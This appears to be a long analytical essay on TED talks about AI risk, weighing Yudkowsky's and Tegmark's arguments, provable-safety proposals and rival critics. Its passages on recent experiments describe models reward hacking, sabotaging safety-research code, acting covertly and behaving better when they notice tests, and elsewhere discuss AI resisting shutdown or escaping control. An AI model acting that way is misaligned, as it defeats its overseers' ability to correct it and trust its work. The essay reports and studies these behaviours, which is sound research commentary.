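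Yudkowsky used a chess comparison to support the claim that people could not stop a smarter AI. He said he couldn't predict how it would defeat humanity, just as he couldn't predict how an audience member would lose to Stockfish, a leading chess program. Anyone who could always predict Stockfish's moves could play as well as Stockfish. Predicting the winner is far easier, because the standard rating formula uses only the two players' ratings and gives a player rated 800 points higher an expected score of about 99 per cent.

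The chess comparison is a good answer to people who refuse to worry until they hear exactly how an AI would win. But both sides in chess start with equal forces, and a strong human player with a large enough head start in pieces can beat the program. Humanity would start with the power stations, the factories and the computers that the AI runs on, and the comparison doesn't show how much extra intelligence would outweigh that advantage. It also assumes that the AI and humanity are opponents.

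Yudkowsky did not explain why a superintelligence would be an opponent until the host asked. He said almost any goal that can never be fully satisfied would give it a reason to use more and more material and energy. It could kill people as a side effect, or to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Russell's coffee robot kept itself from being switched off for a similar reason. The argument is weaker for a machine whose goals are all limited, though Yudkowsky said a single unlimited goal would be enough.

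### What six minutes left out

Yudkowsky referred listeners who wanted more to his essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which gives 43 numbered points. One supports his claim about approval with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured only leaving more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. Yudkowsky infers that even intensive training towards an exact, simple goal does not produce a mind with that goal.

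The essay also argues, as Bostrom did with his smile example, that a system may behave well only while it is too weak to overpower people. Tools that read a model's internal workings might reveal the danger earlier, but Yudkowsky warns against training a model to satisfy such a tool, because the training would remove some bad thoughts and make others harder to detect.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the case for general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its version of the evolution argument is that evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, but people later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost none. The book also tells a story about a fictional AI called Sable that escapes and destroys humanity. It compares alignment to space probes, which engineers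 can't repair after launch; nuclear reactors, which can run out of control faster than operators can react; and computer security, where attackers search for the one case the designers overlooked.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares listed five questions people might start with: how AIs get smarter, whether they can, why they would want strange things, why wanting strange things would lead them to kill people, and how they would do it. In his prepared talk, Yudkowsky assumed that AIs can get smarter and only sketched an answer to why they would want strange things, the question his critics have focused on.

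### Replies to Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, answered Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that AI might well deliberately take power from humanity. But he thought Yudkowsky often moved between the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and the claim that they can learn nothing useful from failures before it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because researchers can deliberately produce small versions of a failure in weak systems and test remedies on them.

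Christiano also thought animal breeding was a better analogy than natural selection, because developers deliberately choose what to reward. He argued that people bred for friendliness would probably be friendly across the range of abilities people have today, though the breeding might fail at abilities far beyond that. He expected weaker AI systems to speed up research, including alignment research, before any system could easily defeat humanity.

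Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, criticized the evolution analogy on different grounds in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), published a month before the TED talk. He argued that evolution selected genes that built brains capable of learning, and that people's values then developed through what they learned during their lives. He compared training an AI to this learning rather than to the selection of genes. He therefore considered the gap between evolution's "goal" and human wishes poor evidence about the gap between a developer's aims and a model's.

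Pope's reply greatly weakens the analogy but does not show that approval training works. Children also learn from approval, and some grow up to want things that would horrify their parents. Without the analogy, researchers have to find out by experiment how far a model's good behaviour extends beyond its training.

In *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the 2025 book, Clara Collier wrote that its argument depends on a sudden jump in ability that the book does little to defend. If ability rises gradually, developers get many chances to learn from systems that are dangerous but too weak to kill everyone. The philosopher William MacAskill, another reviewer, objected that an AI could be imperfectly aligned without having a goal of taking over. Both objections are reasonable, but a gradual rise helps only if failures become visible while systems are still weak. The list gives a reason to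 fear that they won't.

Experiments since the talk provide some evidence on both sides. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. Nobody had intended the training to change its behaviour outside coding. The effect disappeared when the training examples included a harmless reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class. Good behaviour might spread in the same way, though the experiment did not test that.

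*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) came closer to testing Yudkowsky's claim about approval. An Anthropic model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways. In one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12 per cent of the time. After RLHF on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it used software tools to carry out tasks as an agent. This is the pattern Yudkowsky predicted, but the researchers found it in a model too weak to do serious damage, as Christiano had said they could. They also found a simple remedy. When they told the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere.

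A third experiment shows why good test results can be hard to interpret. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its users' or developers' wishes. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model also became more likely to notice that it was being tested, which explained part of the fall.

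These experiments are strong evidence that researchers can learn something before the critical try. But they cannot show that the remedies will work on a system much smarter than the researchers, and Yudkowsky's argument depends mainly on whether they will. He also claimed in the list that people could not check such a system's plans. Christiano replied that checking work is usually much easier than producing it. This is especially true in mathematics, and Tegmark's proposal relies on it.

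### Tegmark in 2018 and 2023

By 2023 Tegmark thought his 2018 warning had been too mild, and he told the audience he was surprised that governments had let companies get so far without meaningful regulation. He kept several parts of the earlier talk, including a landscape in which high ground represents tasks that are hard for AI and a rising sea represents what AI can already do.

| Point | 2018 | 2023 |
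|---|---|---|
| Examples of progress | Robots doing backflips, fake faces, AlphaZero at Go and chess | Dancing robots, better image generators, a fake Tom Cruise, language models |
| Who is trying to build AGI | "Our species", out of curiosity and for economic reasons | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as a stated goal |
| Main danger | AGI that is good at pursuing goals people do not share | Machines taking control, as the default outcome |
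| Extinction | "Maybe even", at the end of a list that begins with dictatorship | A risk that heads of AI companies themselves acknowledge |
| Main safeguard | Machines that understand, adopt and keep human goals | Programs with a proof that they obey a human specification |
| Superintelligence | Potentially "awesome", if its values match ours | Unnecessary for many of the benefits of AI |
| Closing image | An "age of amazement" | Icarus flying too close to the sun |

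In 2018, before ChatGPT, Tegmark had already called learning from mistakes "a lousy strategy" for nuclear weapons and AGI, and said that people should get things right the first time because there might be no other. Yudkowsky's first-try premise is almost the same, but Tegmark used it to recommend what he called safety engineering. NASA had worked through everything that could go wrong before the Apollo 11 mission, and he wanted AI researchers to do the same. His talk then covered a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, the sharing of wealth from AI and more money for safety research. In April 2023, Yudkowsky complained that there was still nothing resembling a real engineering plan for him to criticise.

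Tegmark's talks differed most in the kind of AI he wanted. In 2018 he considered three futures, in which people kept superintelligence under control "like an enslaved god", accepted it as humanity's successor, or gave it values that matched their own. He preferred the third, and credited the idea of "friendly AI" to Yudkowsky. He worried that a controlled superintelligence might break out, and that its power would corrupt whoever controlled it.

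In 2023 Tegmark returned to the problem of control, this time relying on mathematical proof instead of a disconnected computer. If the proofs work, they deal with the risk of a breakout, but they do much less about who controls the system. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the paper behind the proposal, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest binding rules for changing the system's instructions, such as a voting procedure. They also concede that no amount of technical work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its government.

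Tegmark went further at a conference in Lisbon in November 2024, where he called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" and argued for controllable "tool AI" instead, according to Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024). In 2018 he had told the TED audience that most people in a poll wanted superintelligence, and that giving up on better technology would be suicide "from a cosmic perspective". Tool AI is still advanced technology, so he did not reverse his view on giving up technology, but he no longer thought a good future required AGI.

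### From specification to proof

In the proposal, a person first works with AI to write a specification, an exact statement of what a program must and must not do. A powerful AI then writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A small, simple program called a proof checker examines the proof step by step, and people run the new program only if every step is valid. This method, called formal verification, is decades old, but people have had to do most of the work of finding the proofs.

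A specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, so the specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. The proof checker can't detect that this second requirement is missing, because it only compares the program with the specification a person wrote.

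Nobody has to trust the AI that writes the program or understand the program itself. Tegmark compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise once found. If a proof were a string of 40 symbols and each could be one of two characters, there would be about 1.1 trillion strings to search, but checking one would mean reading only 40 symbols. The AI may write the program and the proof, but it must never write the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker of only 300 lines of Python, short enough for a person to inspect.

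The same arithmetic is why they hope language models will speed up the search. If a model can split the proof into two independent halves of 20 symbols each, there are only about 2 million strings to search. Good programmers reason about large programs in parts, and a model could learn to do the same.

Tegmark and Omohundro want computer chips that will not run any program without a valid proof, and similar locks on drones and on machines that make DNA. They also expect that the final, powerful programs will generally not be neural networks, the kind of system Yudkowsky described, because the inside of a language model is too messy to prove much about. A neural network would first learn a task, and what it learned would then have to be converted into ordinary code. Tegmark had been working on this for some time, and in 2022 he described a program from his group that recovers physics formulas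 from data, according to 80,000 Hours' *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*. The program took an hour to work out that planets move in ellipses, which had taken Johannes Kepler four years.

### The addition example

Tegmark demonstrated the whole process with binary addition, in which every digit is 0 or 1. He used the example at TED and again in December in *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023). To add 011 to 011 (3 plus 3), a person starts on the right, where 1 plus 1 makes 10, so they write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 1 plus 1 plus the carried 1 makes 11, so they write 1 and carry 1. The last column has only the carried 1, so the answer is 110, or 6.

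Tegmark and his colleague Ziming Liu trained a recurrent neural network, which reads its input one step at a time and keeps a memory between steps, until it could do such sums perfectly. They did not know how the network was adding the numbers. A second program then automatically analyzed the network and produced Python code that did the same job.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) describes the technique, called MIPS. The network's memory is a set of decimal numbers with no obvious meaning. MIPS looks for a way to represent it with whole numbers, which turns the network into a machine with a limited number of distinct states. Binary addition needs only two states, one for carrying 0 and one for carrying 1. Two input digits and a carry have eight possible combinations, and MIPS searches for a short formula that covers them all. The digit to write is 1 if an odd number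 of the three inputs are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are.

The last stage was a proof in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. A proof for addition can show that after every column, the digits written so far, plus the carry at its proper place value, equal the sum of the digits read so far. This is true before the first column, when everything is 0. If it is true before a column, the eight cases show that it is also true afterward. It is therefore true at the end, however long the numbers are. Testing could not establish this, because two 64-digit binary numbers can form about 3.4 × 10^38 different pairs.

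The proof applies to the Python code, so the code need not work exactly as the network does. People would run the code and discard the network.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 small tasks, and it solved 32. GPT-4, writing code directly, solved 30 but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. Together they solved 43. This is a respectable start, but all 62 tasks had a definite procedure that a recurrent network could learn. Addition also has an exact definition that everybody accepts, while nobody has one for a good translation or sound medical advice.

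In *Provably Safe AI*, a later talk with the same title as his December one, Tegmark (2025) conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of what they know into code. He points out that a cat cannot write down any of its knowledge, whereas a person can write down some. But Tegmark and Omohundro had already noted that if a system has to be as intelligent as a person before it can explain itself in code, the method may become available only after AGI exists. They hope that a separate AI with full access to the weights could turn the network's knowledge into code earlier.

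### Specifying "harmless"

The main objection to the proposal is that nobody knows how to write a specification that rules out harm in the physical world. Tegmark and Omohundro propose, as one safeguard, a biochemical AI that releases only designs that are provably safe for humans. Such a proof would need a mathematical model of the human body that was accurate for every possible molecule. No such model exists, which is why drug companies run trials on people.

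The comparison with drug regulation therefore supports a weaker standard than proof, because regulators accept statistical evidence that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms. In December 2023 Tegmark began by asking for systems that could not cause harm under the laws of physics, and ended by saying that AGI should at least have quantitative safety bounds, like the percentage of patients who suffer side effects. Such bounds are a more realistic aim, but they lack the certainty that made the proposal attractive against a superintelligent opponent.

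Even a correct proof about a physical device depends on known physics. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove a real AGI safe in advance and pointed out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics changes. Yudkowsky made a similar point at TED, saying that if someone sent the design of an air conditioner to the 11th century, the people who built it would be surprised by the cold air because they did not know how temperature depends on pressure.

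Surprises of this kind have already happened in computing. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip could electrically disturb neighbouring rows, allowing a program to change data it had no permission to touch. A proof that treated the memory as perfect would have missed this. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to cover the hardware too, with limits on the error in every physical model, as well as sensors for heat, radiation and other signs of tampering. They list this among the unsolved problems.

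They also argue that anything less than proof must fail. They say a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel implies that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AGI may find. This is right in principle for a computer with a finite number of states and a complete description. But a proof may exist and be far too long for anyone to find, so the lack of a known proof does not show that a flaw exists. The theorem also does not help with a biological or social system that nobody has fully described.

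The best reply to the objection is to start with requirements that are much easier to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest first proving that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, or that an encrypted message stays private, and leaving requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" until later. Engineers have already verified seL4, the core of an operating system, though it took great effort. Verified software would make it harder for criminals to steal a powerful AI and for an AI to break out of the computers it runs on, but it would not stop an AI from persuading an employee to hand over a password. Starting with these requirements makes the proposal a promising way to improve computer security, but it does not support the claim in the paper's subtitle that proof is "the only path to controllable AGI".

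### AI-written verified code since 2023

Tegmark's prediction that AI would transform formal verification has held up better than his hopes for specifying safety. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro admitted that no AI was yet good enough at verifying code for their purposes. Two years later Tegmark reported that AI's success rate at proving existing programs correct had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. His group had also tested a harder task he calls vericoding, in which a person supplies only the specification and the AI writes the program and the proof. AI systems succeeded on 82 per cent of these tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean.

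The results in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) suggest that some of these figures combine the successes of several models. On 782 tasks that required a proof for an existing Dafny program, the best single model, Anthropic's Opus, solved 89.2 per cent. Counting a task as solved if any model solved it raises the figure to 96.8 per cent. Combining models is legitimate here because a proof checker rejects every wrong answer and a user can keep the one that passes, but a user with only one model should expect a lower success rate.

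Scores also vary greatly with the language and the model. On a set of 4,006 programming tasks in Lean, GPT-5 solved 38 per cent and the next best model solved 12.7 per cent. On another set of about 157 tasks, GPT-5 solved 76.4 per cent in Dafny but 30.7 per cent in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. Adding a description of the task in ordinary English lowered both scores.

Most of these tests use short, separate programs with specifications already written. Researchers have begun to work on proofs inside larger projects. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses Dalek Bench, a benchmark in which an AI must complete or repair Lean proofs in an existing codebase. Tegmark's group is working to verify Signal, which he expects to become the first formally verified messaging app. A proof could show that Signal's code keeps messages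 private, as its specification defines privacy, but not that the messages are harmless.

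## Other speakers on the same stages

Unlike most people who spoke about AI at TED events, Yudkowsky and Tegmark both started from the danger of superintelligence, though they disagreed about remedies. Some of the other speakers thought the danger was imaginary, and others cared more about programs that employers, courts and students were already using.

### Tufekci and Booch in 2016

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci spoke at the same TEDSummit as Harris. In *Machine intelligence makes human morals more important*, Tufekci (2016) objected that organisations were handing computers questions with no agreed answer, such as whom to hire or which convict is likely to reoffend. Engineers know they have failed if a bridge falls down, but a company has no such clear sign that it has hired the wrong person. She did not mention superintelligence.

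Machine learning makes this worse, because it is hard to tell what a program has learned. Tufekci described a hiring program that learns from the records of a company's best employees. It might reject people likely to become depressed, since a friend of hers had built a system that predicted depression from social media months before any symptoms. The employer could not discover this by reading the code, which has no variable for the risk of depression.

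She also discussed software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The investigative newsroom ProPublica had found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. The company behind the software replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups, and both claims can be true. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, two-thirds of those labelled high-risk reoffend, as do a quarter of those labelled low-risk. If 60 people in the first group and 24 in the second are labelled high-risk, then 40 per cent of the first group's non-reoffenders are wrongly labelled, compared with 12 per cent of the second's. A court can't calculate which kind of fairness to prefer, so the example supports Tufekci's claim that such questions have no single right answer.

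Tufekci and Bostrom both feared machines that optimise the wrong thing. Bostrom hoped that a clever enough machine would learn what people value. The programs Tufekci described had learned human prejudices from human records. Bostrom could reply that a superintelligence would distinguish what people do from what they would endorse, but somebody would still have to decide what it should do when people disagree. Tufekci wanted to audit the programs and keep people responsible for the decisions. This suits a hiring program better than a superintelligence, which might deceive its auditors.

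Grady Booch, IBM's chief scientist for software engineering, answered Bostrom by name in *Don't fear superintelligent AI*. He gave the talk in late 2016 at TED@IBM, an event TED held with the company, and it was online by the following February. He said engineers teach modern AI systems rather than program them, and so pass on their values. In his example, an AI legal assistant would absorb the mercy and justice in the law along with its text. Tufekci's example of the courts counts against this, and a machine could also understand mercy without acting on it.

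Booch also argued that "super knowing is very different than super doing". HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, could threaten the crew only because it controlled the whole ship. Booch said that a superintelligence would need similar control of the world, that nobody was building a system with such control, and that people could always unplug it. This is a fair challenge to Bostrom, whose talk said little about how a machine would gain so much power. But Booch was working on an AI for a mission to Mars. Radio signals take 13 minutes on average to get there, so the plan was to put mission control inside the spacecraft. People may also hand over control on Earth because a machine can respond sooner than they can. A few months later, Russell used the example of a coffee robot to explain why unplugging a machine might not be simple.

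Booch also got Bostrom's argument wrong. He described machines whose thirst for information leads them to discover goals contrary to human needs, but Bostrom mainly worried about a machine that pursues exactly the goal its builders gave it.

### Choi and Marcus on unreliable systems

By TED2023, critics could test a famous AI system and report its mistakes. Choi, in *Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid*, gave three examples from GPT-4:

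- Five items of clothing take five hours to dry in the sun. Asked how long 30 items would take, GPT-4 answered 30 hours.
- Asked how to measure six litres with a 12-litre jug and a six-litre jug, it gave a long series of pourings instead of telling her to fill the smaller jug.
- Asked whether cycling over a bridge suspended above nails and broken glass would cause a flat tyre, it said this was highly likely.

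The first two questions look like familiar school exercises, and GPT-4 seems to have applied the usual method, even though clothes dry side by side and one jug is already the right size. Choi compared common sense to dark matter because the unspoken rules of how the world works affect how people use language but rarely appear in the text. She doubted that larger models would acquire common sense, and said nobody reaches the Moon by making the tallest building taller one inch at a time. When Anderson objected that recent progress had felt much faster than that, she conceded that nobody yet knew whether scale would be enough.

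Choi connected these small failures to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that kills people to make paper clips. Forbidding it to kill humans would not help, she said, because it might then kill all the trees, and nobody could list everything else it shouldn't do. Bostrom made the same point about badly stated goals, but Choi gave a different cause. In her version the machine lacks a basic understanding of human values, so common sense would prevent the disaster. It would not help in Bostrom's version, where the machine may understand those values perfectly and have no reason to act on them.

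Marcus (2023), in *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, was more concerned with false information. Language models could produce convincing stories about anything, and even professional editors had missed the errors. Cool Hunting reported that his examples included Washington Post articles that a model had invented to support its claims. He also worried about bias, about models that might help design chemical weapons, and about AutoGPT, a program in which one AI system directs another. Booch's argument had relied on a gap between what AI knows and what it can do, and programs like AutoGPT were an early attempt to close that gap.

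Marcus traced the unreliability to the way neural networks store knowledge, as statistics about words rather than facts about things. In his example, someone asks a chatbot what religion the first Jewish president of the United States will be, and it gives a long, evasive answer although the question contains the answer. He thought safety rules built on such statistics would be equally unreliable, and said people had got around GPT-4's rules within five minutes. He proposed combining neural networks with the older AI tradition of explicit facts and logic, and called for an international agency to govern AI.

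### Brockman's case for gradual release

Choi and Marcus took a model's mistakes as a reason for caution, but Brockman (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT's astonishing potential*, saw them as a reason to release models early. He told Anderson that the alternative was to build a very powerful system in secret, work out how to make it safe, and then switch it on and hope. He did not know how to carry out that plan. He thought that if companies released weaker systems first, people could see what goes wrong while the consequences were small. OpenAI had feared that people would use GPT-3, an earlier model, mainly for political misinformation, but the most common abuse was spam advertising Viagra.

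Brockman also wanted time to improve how people supervise AI. Anyone can check a simple sum, but checking a book summary means reading the book. He compared poor supervision to inspecting only the floor of a child's bedroom, which may teach the child to stuff the toys in the closet. He hoped AI would help with the checking, and showed GPT-4 using a web browser to correct its own mistake about two dates.

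Brockman's last argument was about what he called an overhang. Computers and algorithms keep improving whether or not anyone combines them into a powerful AI. If everybody waits, the first group to combine them will make a sudden leap, and nobody will have had time to adjust. He would rather have had 500 years to prepare than five, but he didn't think anyone had that choice.

The overhang argument depends on the ingredients improving at much the same rate whatever OpenAI does. Anderson challenged him on this, saying that the release of ChatGPT had sent Google, Meta and others scrambling to catch up, and that critics accused OpenAI of forcing them to release products without proper safeguards. If a release draws in money and rivals, it speeds up the improvements that society needs time to absorb. Gradual release can still reveal problems that no laboratory would find. But it gives society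 time to adapt only if the steps come slowly enough, and a company with rivals close behind cannot set the pace alone.

### Sutskever and Boeree on competition

Two speakers at TED AI in October considered how rivals would behave and reached different conclusions. In *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI*, given on 17 October, Sutskever (2023), then OpenAI's chief scientist, called the gaps in current AI temporary and expected computers to become smarter than people. He also said that AGI could work on its own successor and might "go rogue", much as Bostrom had warned.

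Sutskever based his hope on self-interest, arguing that as people see what AI can do, they will understand how much is at stake, and competitors will start to share what they know about safety. He pointed to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and to OpenAI's promise to help a rival that was far ahead and close to AGI instead of competing with it.

Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player, was less confident that self-interest would lead to cooperation. In *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*, she agreed that competition often does good, as when car makers compete on safety, but said it can also trap people in a contest that leaves them all worse off. News outlets that compete for attention, for instance, turn to clickbait and lose the public's trust. She feared that AI companies were in the same kind of trap.

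An invented example shows what divides them. Two companies each choose whether to take time over safety or to rush, and higher numbers are better for the first company:

| What the companies do | Value if only the race matters | Value if rushing endangers everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Both take time | 3 | 3 |
| Only the first rushes | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both rush | 2 | 0.5 |
| Only the second rushes | 1 | -0.5 |

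In the middle column, the first company does better by rushing whatever the second does, because 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 1. The second company reasons the same way, so both rush and get 2 when they could have had 3, which is Boeree's trap. The last column subtracts 1.5 wherever either company rushes, to account for the risk of a disaster that would hit both. Now a company that expects its rival to take time does better by taking time too, which is Sutskever's hope. But a company that expects its rival to rush still does better by rushing. Shared fear therefore makes cooperation possible but not certain, and each company also needs some way to check what the other is doing.

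### Luccioni and the charge of distraction

Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, spoke at TEDWomen in October 2023. Her talk, *AI Is Dangerous, But Not For The Reasons You Think*, began with an email from a stranger telling her that her work would end humanity. She said that nobody knew what would happen in 10 or 20 years, but that AI was already causing harm.

She started with energy. Training BLOOM, an open language model she had helped build, used as much energy as 30 homes use in a year and emitted 25 tons of carbon dioxide. That is less than two average Americans emit in a year, so the figure for one model is not alarming in itself. Her evidence on larger models and everyday use was better. GPT-3's emissions were about 20 times as high as BLOOM's, and using a large language model instead of a smaller, more efficient one produced 14 times as much carbon for the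 same task. She said most companies neither measured nor disclosed these emissions.

Luccioni then discussed developers' use of artists' work without consent, and bias in AI. She described the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom police wrongly accused of carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition system misidentified her. Luccioni had also built a tool to show how image generators depict 150 professions, and found that they greatly over-represented white men. She said she had replied to the stranger's email that the focus on future existential risks was "a distraction" from AI's present harms and the work of reducing them.

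The claim is plausible if it means that attention is limited, since a legislator who spends a hearing on extinction cannot spend it on facial recognition. But Luccioni gave no evidence that concern about extinction had reduced work on bias or emissions, and such concern might equally draw attention to AI in general. A present harm also does not show that a future one is unlikely, just as deaths from heart disease are no reason to ignore a possible pandemic.

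People who think the two concerns need not compete can point to a shared cause, which is developers' limited understanding and control of the systems they train. In 2016 Tufekci described machine learning as training a creature "we don't really understand or control", and in 2023 Yudkowsky said much the same of far larger systems. Better tools for finding out what a model has learned, independent audits and a duty to report failures would help with both a biased hiring program and a dangerous AGI.

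Other remedies do conflict. Luccioni helped to build a model that anyone could download and study, and Choi wanted training data to be public so that outsiders could inspect it. Someone who expects the next model to help terrorists or escape human control has reason to want fewer people to have a copy, because nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it. The two groups would have to choose between openness and restriction based on how dangerous the model is.

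### How the claims of 2023 have held up

Marcus reviewed the TED2023 talks in April 2024 and concluded that he and Choi, the realists, had been the best calibrated. Language models were still unreliable, as Choi had said, and Marcus had been right about bad actors using them more. He was much harder on the optimists. The Wall Street Journal had criticised maths errors by the AI tutor that Sal Khan of Khan Academy had presented, reviewers had harshly criticised an AI assistant worn as a pin, and image generators still had trouble with the alphabet. Yudkowsky's prediction had not come true either, and Marcus thought machines were no closer to having the means or the motive to destroy humanity.

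Marcus was judging his own work, and the one-year period he chose favored cautious predictions. A forecast that an unreliable product will stay unreliable can prove correct within 12 months, whereas a promise to transform education needs longer. Yudkowsky had given no date, so another year of survival was very weak evidence against him. Some of the verdicts soon became outdated, since image generators can now usually spell.

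Choi's three puzzles are similarly dated, since leading models stopped failing them well before 2026. The models' success proves less than it seems to, because the questions and answers have been online since 2023 and developers may have trained on them. A fairer test would use new situations in which the important fact is unstated. Liu and colleagues' tasks came close to this by giving incomplete instructions, and leading models often failed them in 2026. Charging a customer twice is the kind of mistake Choi meant, though the task is much harder than her puzzle about drying clothes.

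Choi's doubts about scale were partly right. Models have grown, but developers have also changed their method by training them to reason at length before they answer. Sutskever's prediction that the gaps were temporary has still proved more accurate than Choi's talk of a moonshot, at least for simple puzzles. Brockman had also reported that GPT-4 could add two 40-digit numbers but often failed when one of them had 35 digits. A model can now avoid this error by writing a line of code to do the sum, and Brockman had shown ChatGPT running code in the same talk. Using code this way is a limited version of the combination of neural networks and explicit logic that Marcus recommended.

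### Which danger comes first

Booch told his audience in 2016 that superintelligence would not threaten them. The three main critics of 2023, Choi, Marcus and Luccioni, did not make that claim. They disputed how urgent the danger was and whether other harms should come first. Choi used Bostrom's paper clip thought experiment to argue for her own research, Marcus wrote that he hoped Yudkowsky's worst fears would never come true, and Luccioni said that nobody knew whether the threat was real.

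The change was only partial. Ng still argued at TED AI that AI would not wipe out humanity, and Booch had already called worry about superintelligence "a dangerous distraction" from problems such as the shrinking need for human labour. Booch was sure that the danger was unreal, while Luccioni made the same argument about priorities without claiming to know. Her position therefore depends more on timelines than his, since it is easy to defend if AGI is 50 years away but much harder if it is five.

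## Urgency and timelines, checked against expert surveys and forecasts

None of the five speakers who warned about superintelligence gave a TED audience his own estimate of the year it would arrive. Bostrom and Tegmark reported other people's estimates, Yudkowsky guessed how many breakthroughs remained rather than how many years, and Harris and Russell offered no estimate.

| Speaker | When | Why act |
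|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2015 | Experts' median for human-level AI is 2040 or 2050, but "nobody really knows" | The control problem needs a solution in advance |
| Harris, 2016 | The date is irrelevant, and 50 years is short | Nobody knows how long it will take to make AI safe |
| Russell, 2017 | No date, though AI is moving faster than expected | There is a strong economic incentive to get this right long before superintelligence |
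| Tegmark, 2018 | Most AI researchers expect AGI within decades | There may be only one chance to get it right |
| Yudkowsky, April 2023 | A "wild guess" of "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers" | Safety work is very far behind |
| Tegmark, October 2023 | Estimates have fallen from decades to a few years | Companies are racing ahead without a convincing safety plan |

A warning about AI can contain two claims, that dangerous machines will arrive soon and that work on safety has to start now. They are easy to confuse because a near date is the most obvious reason to start now. But an early start could also be necessary because the work may take decades, just as a 30-year-old pays into a pension because saving for retirement takes decades.

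The first-wave case for acting did not depend on human-level AI arriving soon. Bostrom quoted the survey median and then, in the transcript on Amara, added that human-level AI could come much later or sooner. He advised having a solution ready "by the time it is needed". Russell pointed to a strong economic incentive to teach machines what people value long before superintelligence, because a single household robot that cooked the family cat would end the industry. In *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, an October 2015 interview in Scientific American, Tegmark, like Bostrom, argued for preparing early. He said the machines people feared did not exist but might in 20, 50 or 100 years, "so we should think about it now". A range that wide is hardly a forecast, so his case for starting now has to rest on something other than timing.

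### Harris and the message from the aliens

Harris made the fullest case for starting early. He was answering AI researchers who told people not to worry because superintelligence was 50 or 100 years away. Harris quoted one of them, without a name, as comparing AI safety to overpopulation on Mars. The comparison is Andrew Ng's. Harris called this appeal to time "a total non sequitur", and his argument can be set out in four steps:

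1. If people keep improving their machines, they will eventually build a superintelligence.
2. Nobody knows how long it will take to learn to do that safely.
3. The safety work could therefore take longer than the time available, even if that is 50 years.
4. So a distant date is no reason to put the work off.

Harris also tried to make 50 years feel short. He showed the audience a chart of 50 years in months, marked with how long the iPhone had existed (nine years) and how long *The Simpsons* had been on television (26 years). Then he borrowed a story from Russell in which an alien civilisation sends a message saying that it will arrive in 50 years and that people should get ready. Harris thought people would feel more urgency about the aliens than they felt about AI. Russell had published a version in 2014, in a newspaper article with Stephen Hawking, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek,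 in which the aliens were a few decades away and humanity replied that it would leave the lights on.

The story works because preparing for the aliens seems sensible from the first day, however far off they are. But people learn from the message that the aliens exist, that they are coming, and when they will arrive. Researchers who put superintelligence a century away doubted all three points about machines. Unlike the aliens, superintelligence will also arrive only if somebody builds it.

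Starting safety work early can matter even if superintelligence is probably decades away, as an example with invented numbers shows. If superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in 20, 50 or 100 years, as in Tegmark's range, and safety work is equally likely to take 10, 30 or 60 years, there are nine combinations. The work finishes too late in three of them if it starts today, and in five if it starts in 25 years. The delay raises the chance of being late from 33 to 56 per cent, even though the average arrival date is 57 years away.

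If everyone knew that superintelligence would take 100 years, however, waiting 25 years would do no harm in this example, because even the slowest safety work would finish in year 85. The date therefore matters. Harris's argument needed a reasonable chance of an early arrival, and the wide disagreement among experts supported that.

Starting early also means that some work will be wasted. Bostrom conceded that some parts of the control problem might have to wait until researchers knew how the machine would be built. The off-switch game, for example, assumes a robot with an explicit estimate of what people want, which the language models of 2023 did not have. The risk of wasted work is a reason to start with a small number of researchers, but only a weak reason not to start at all.

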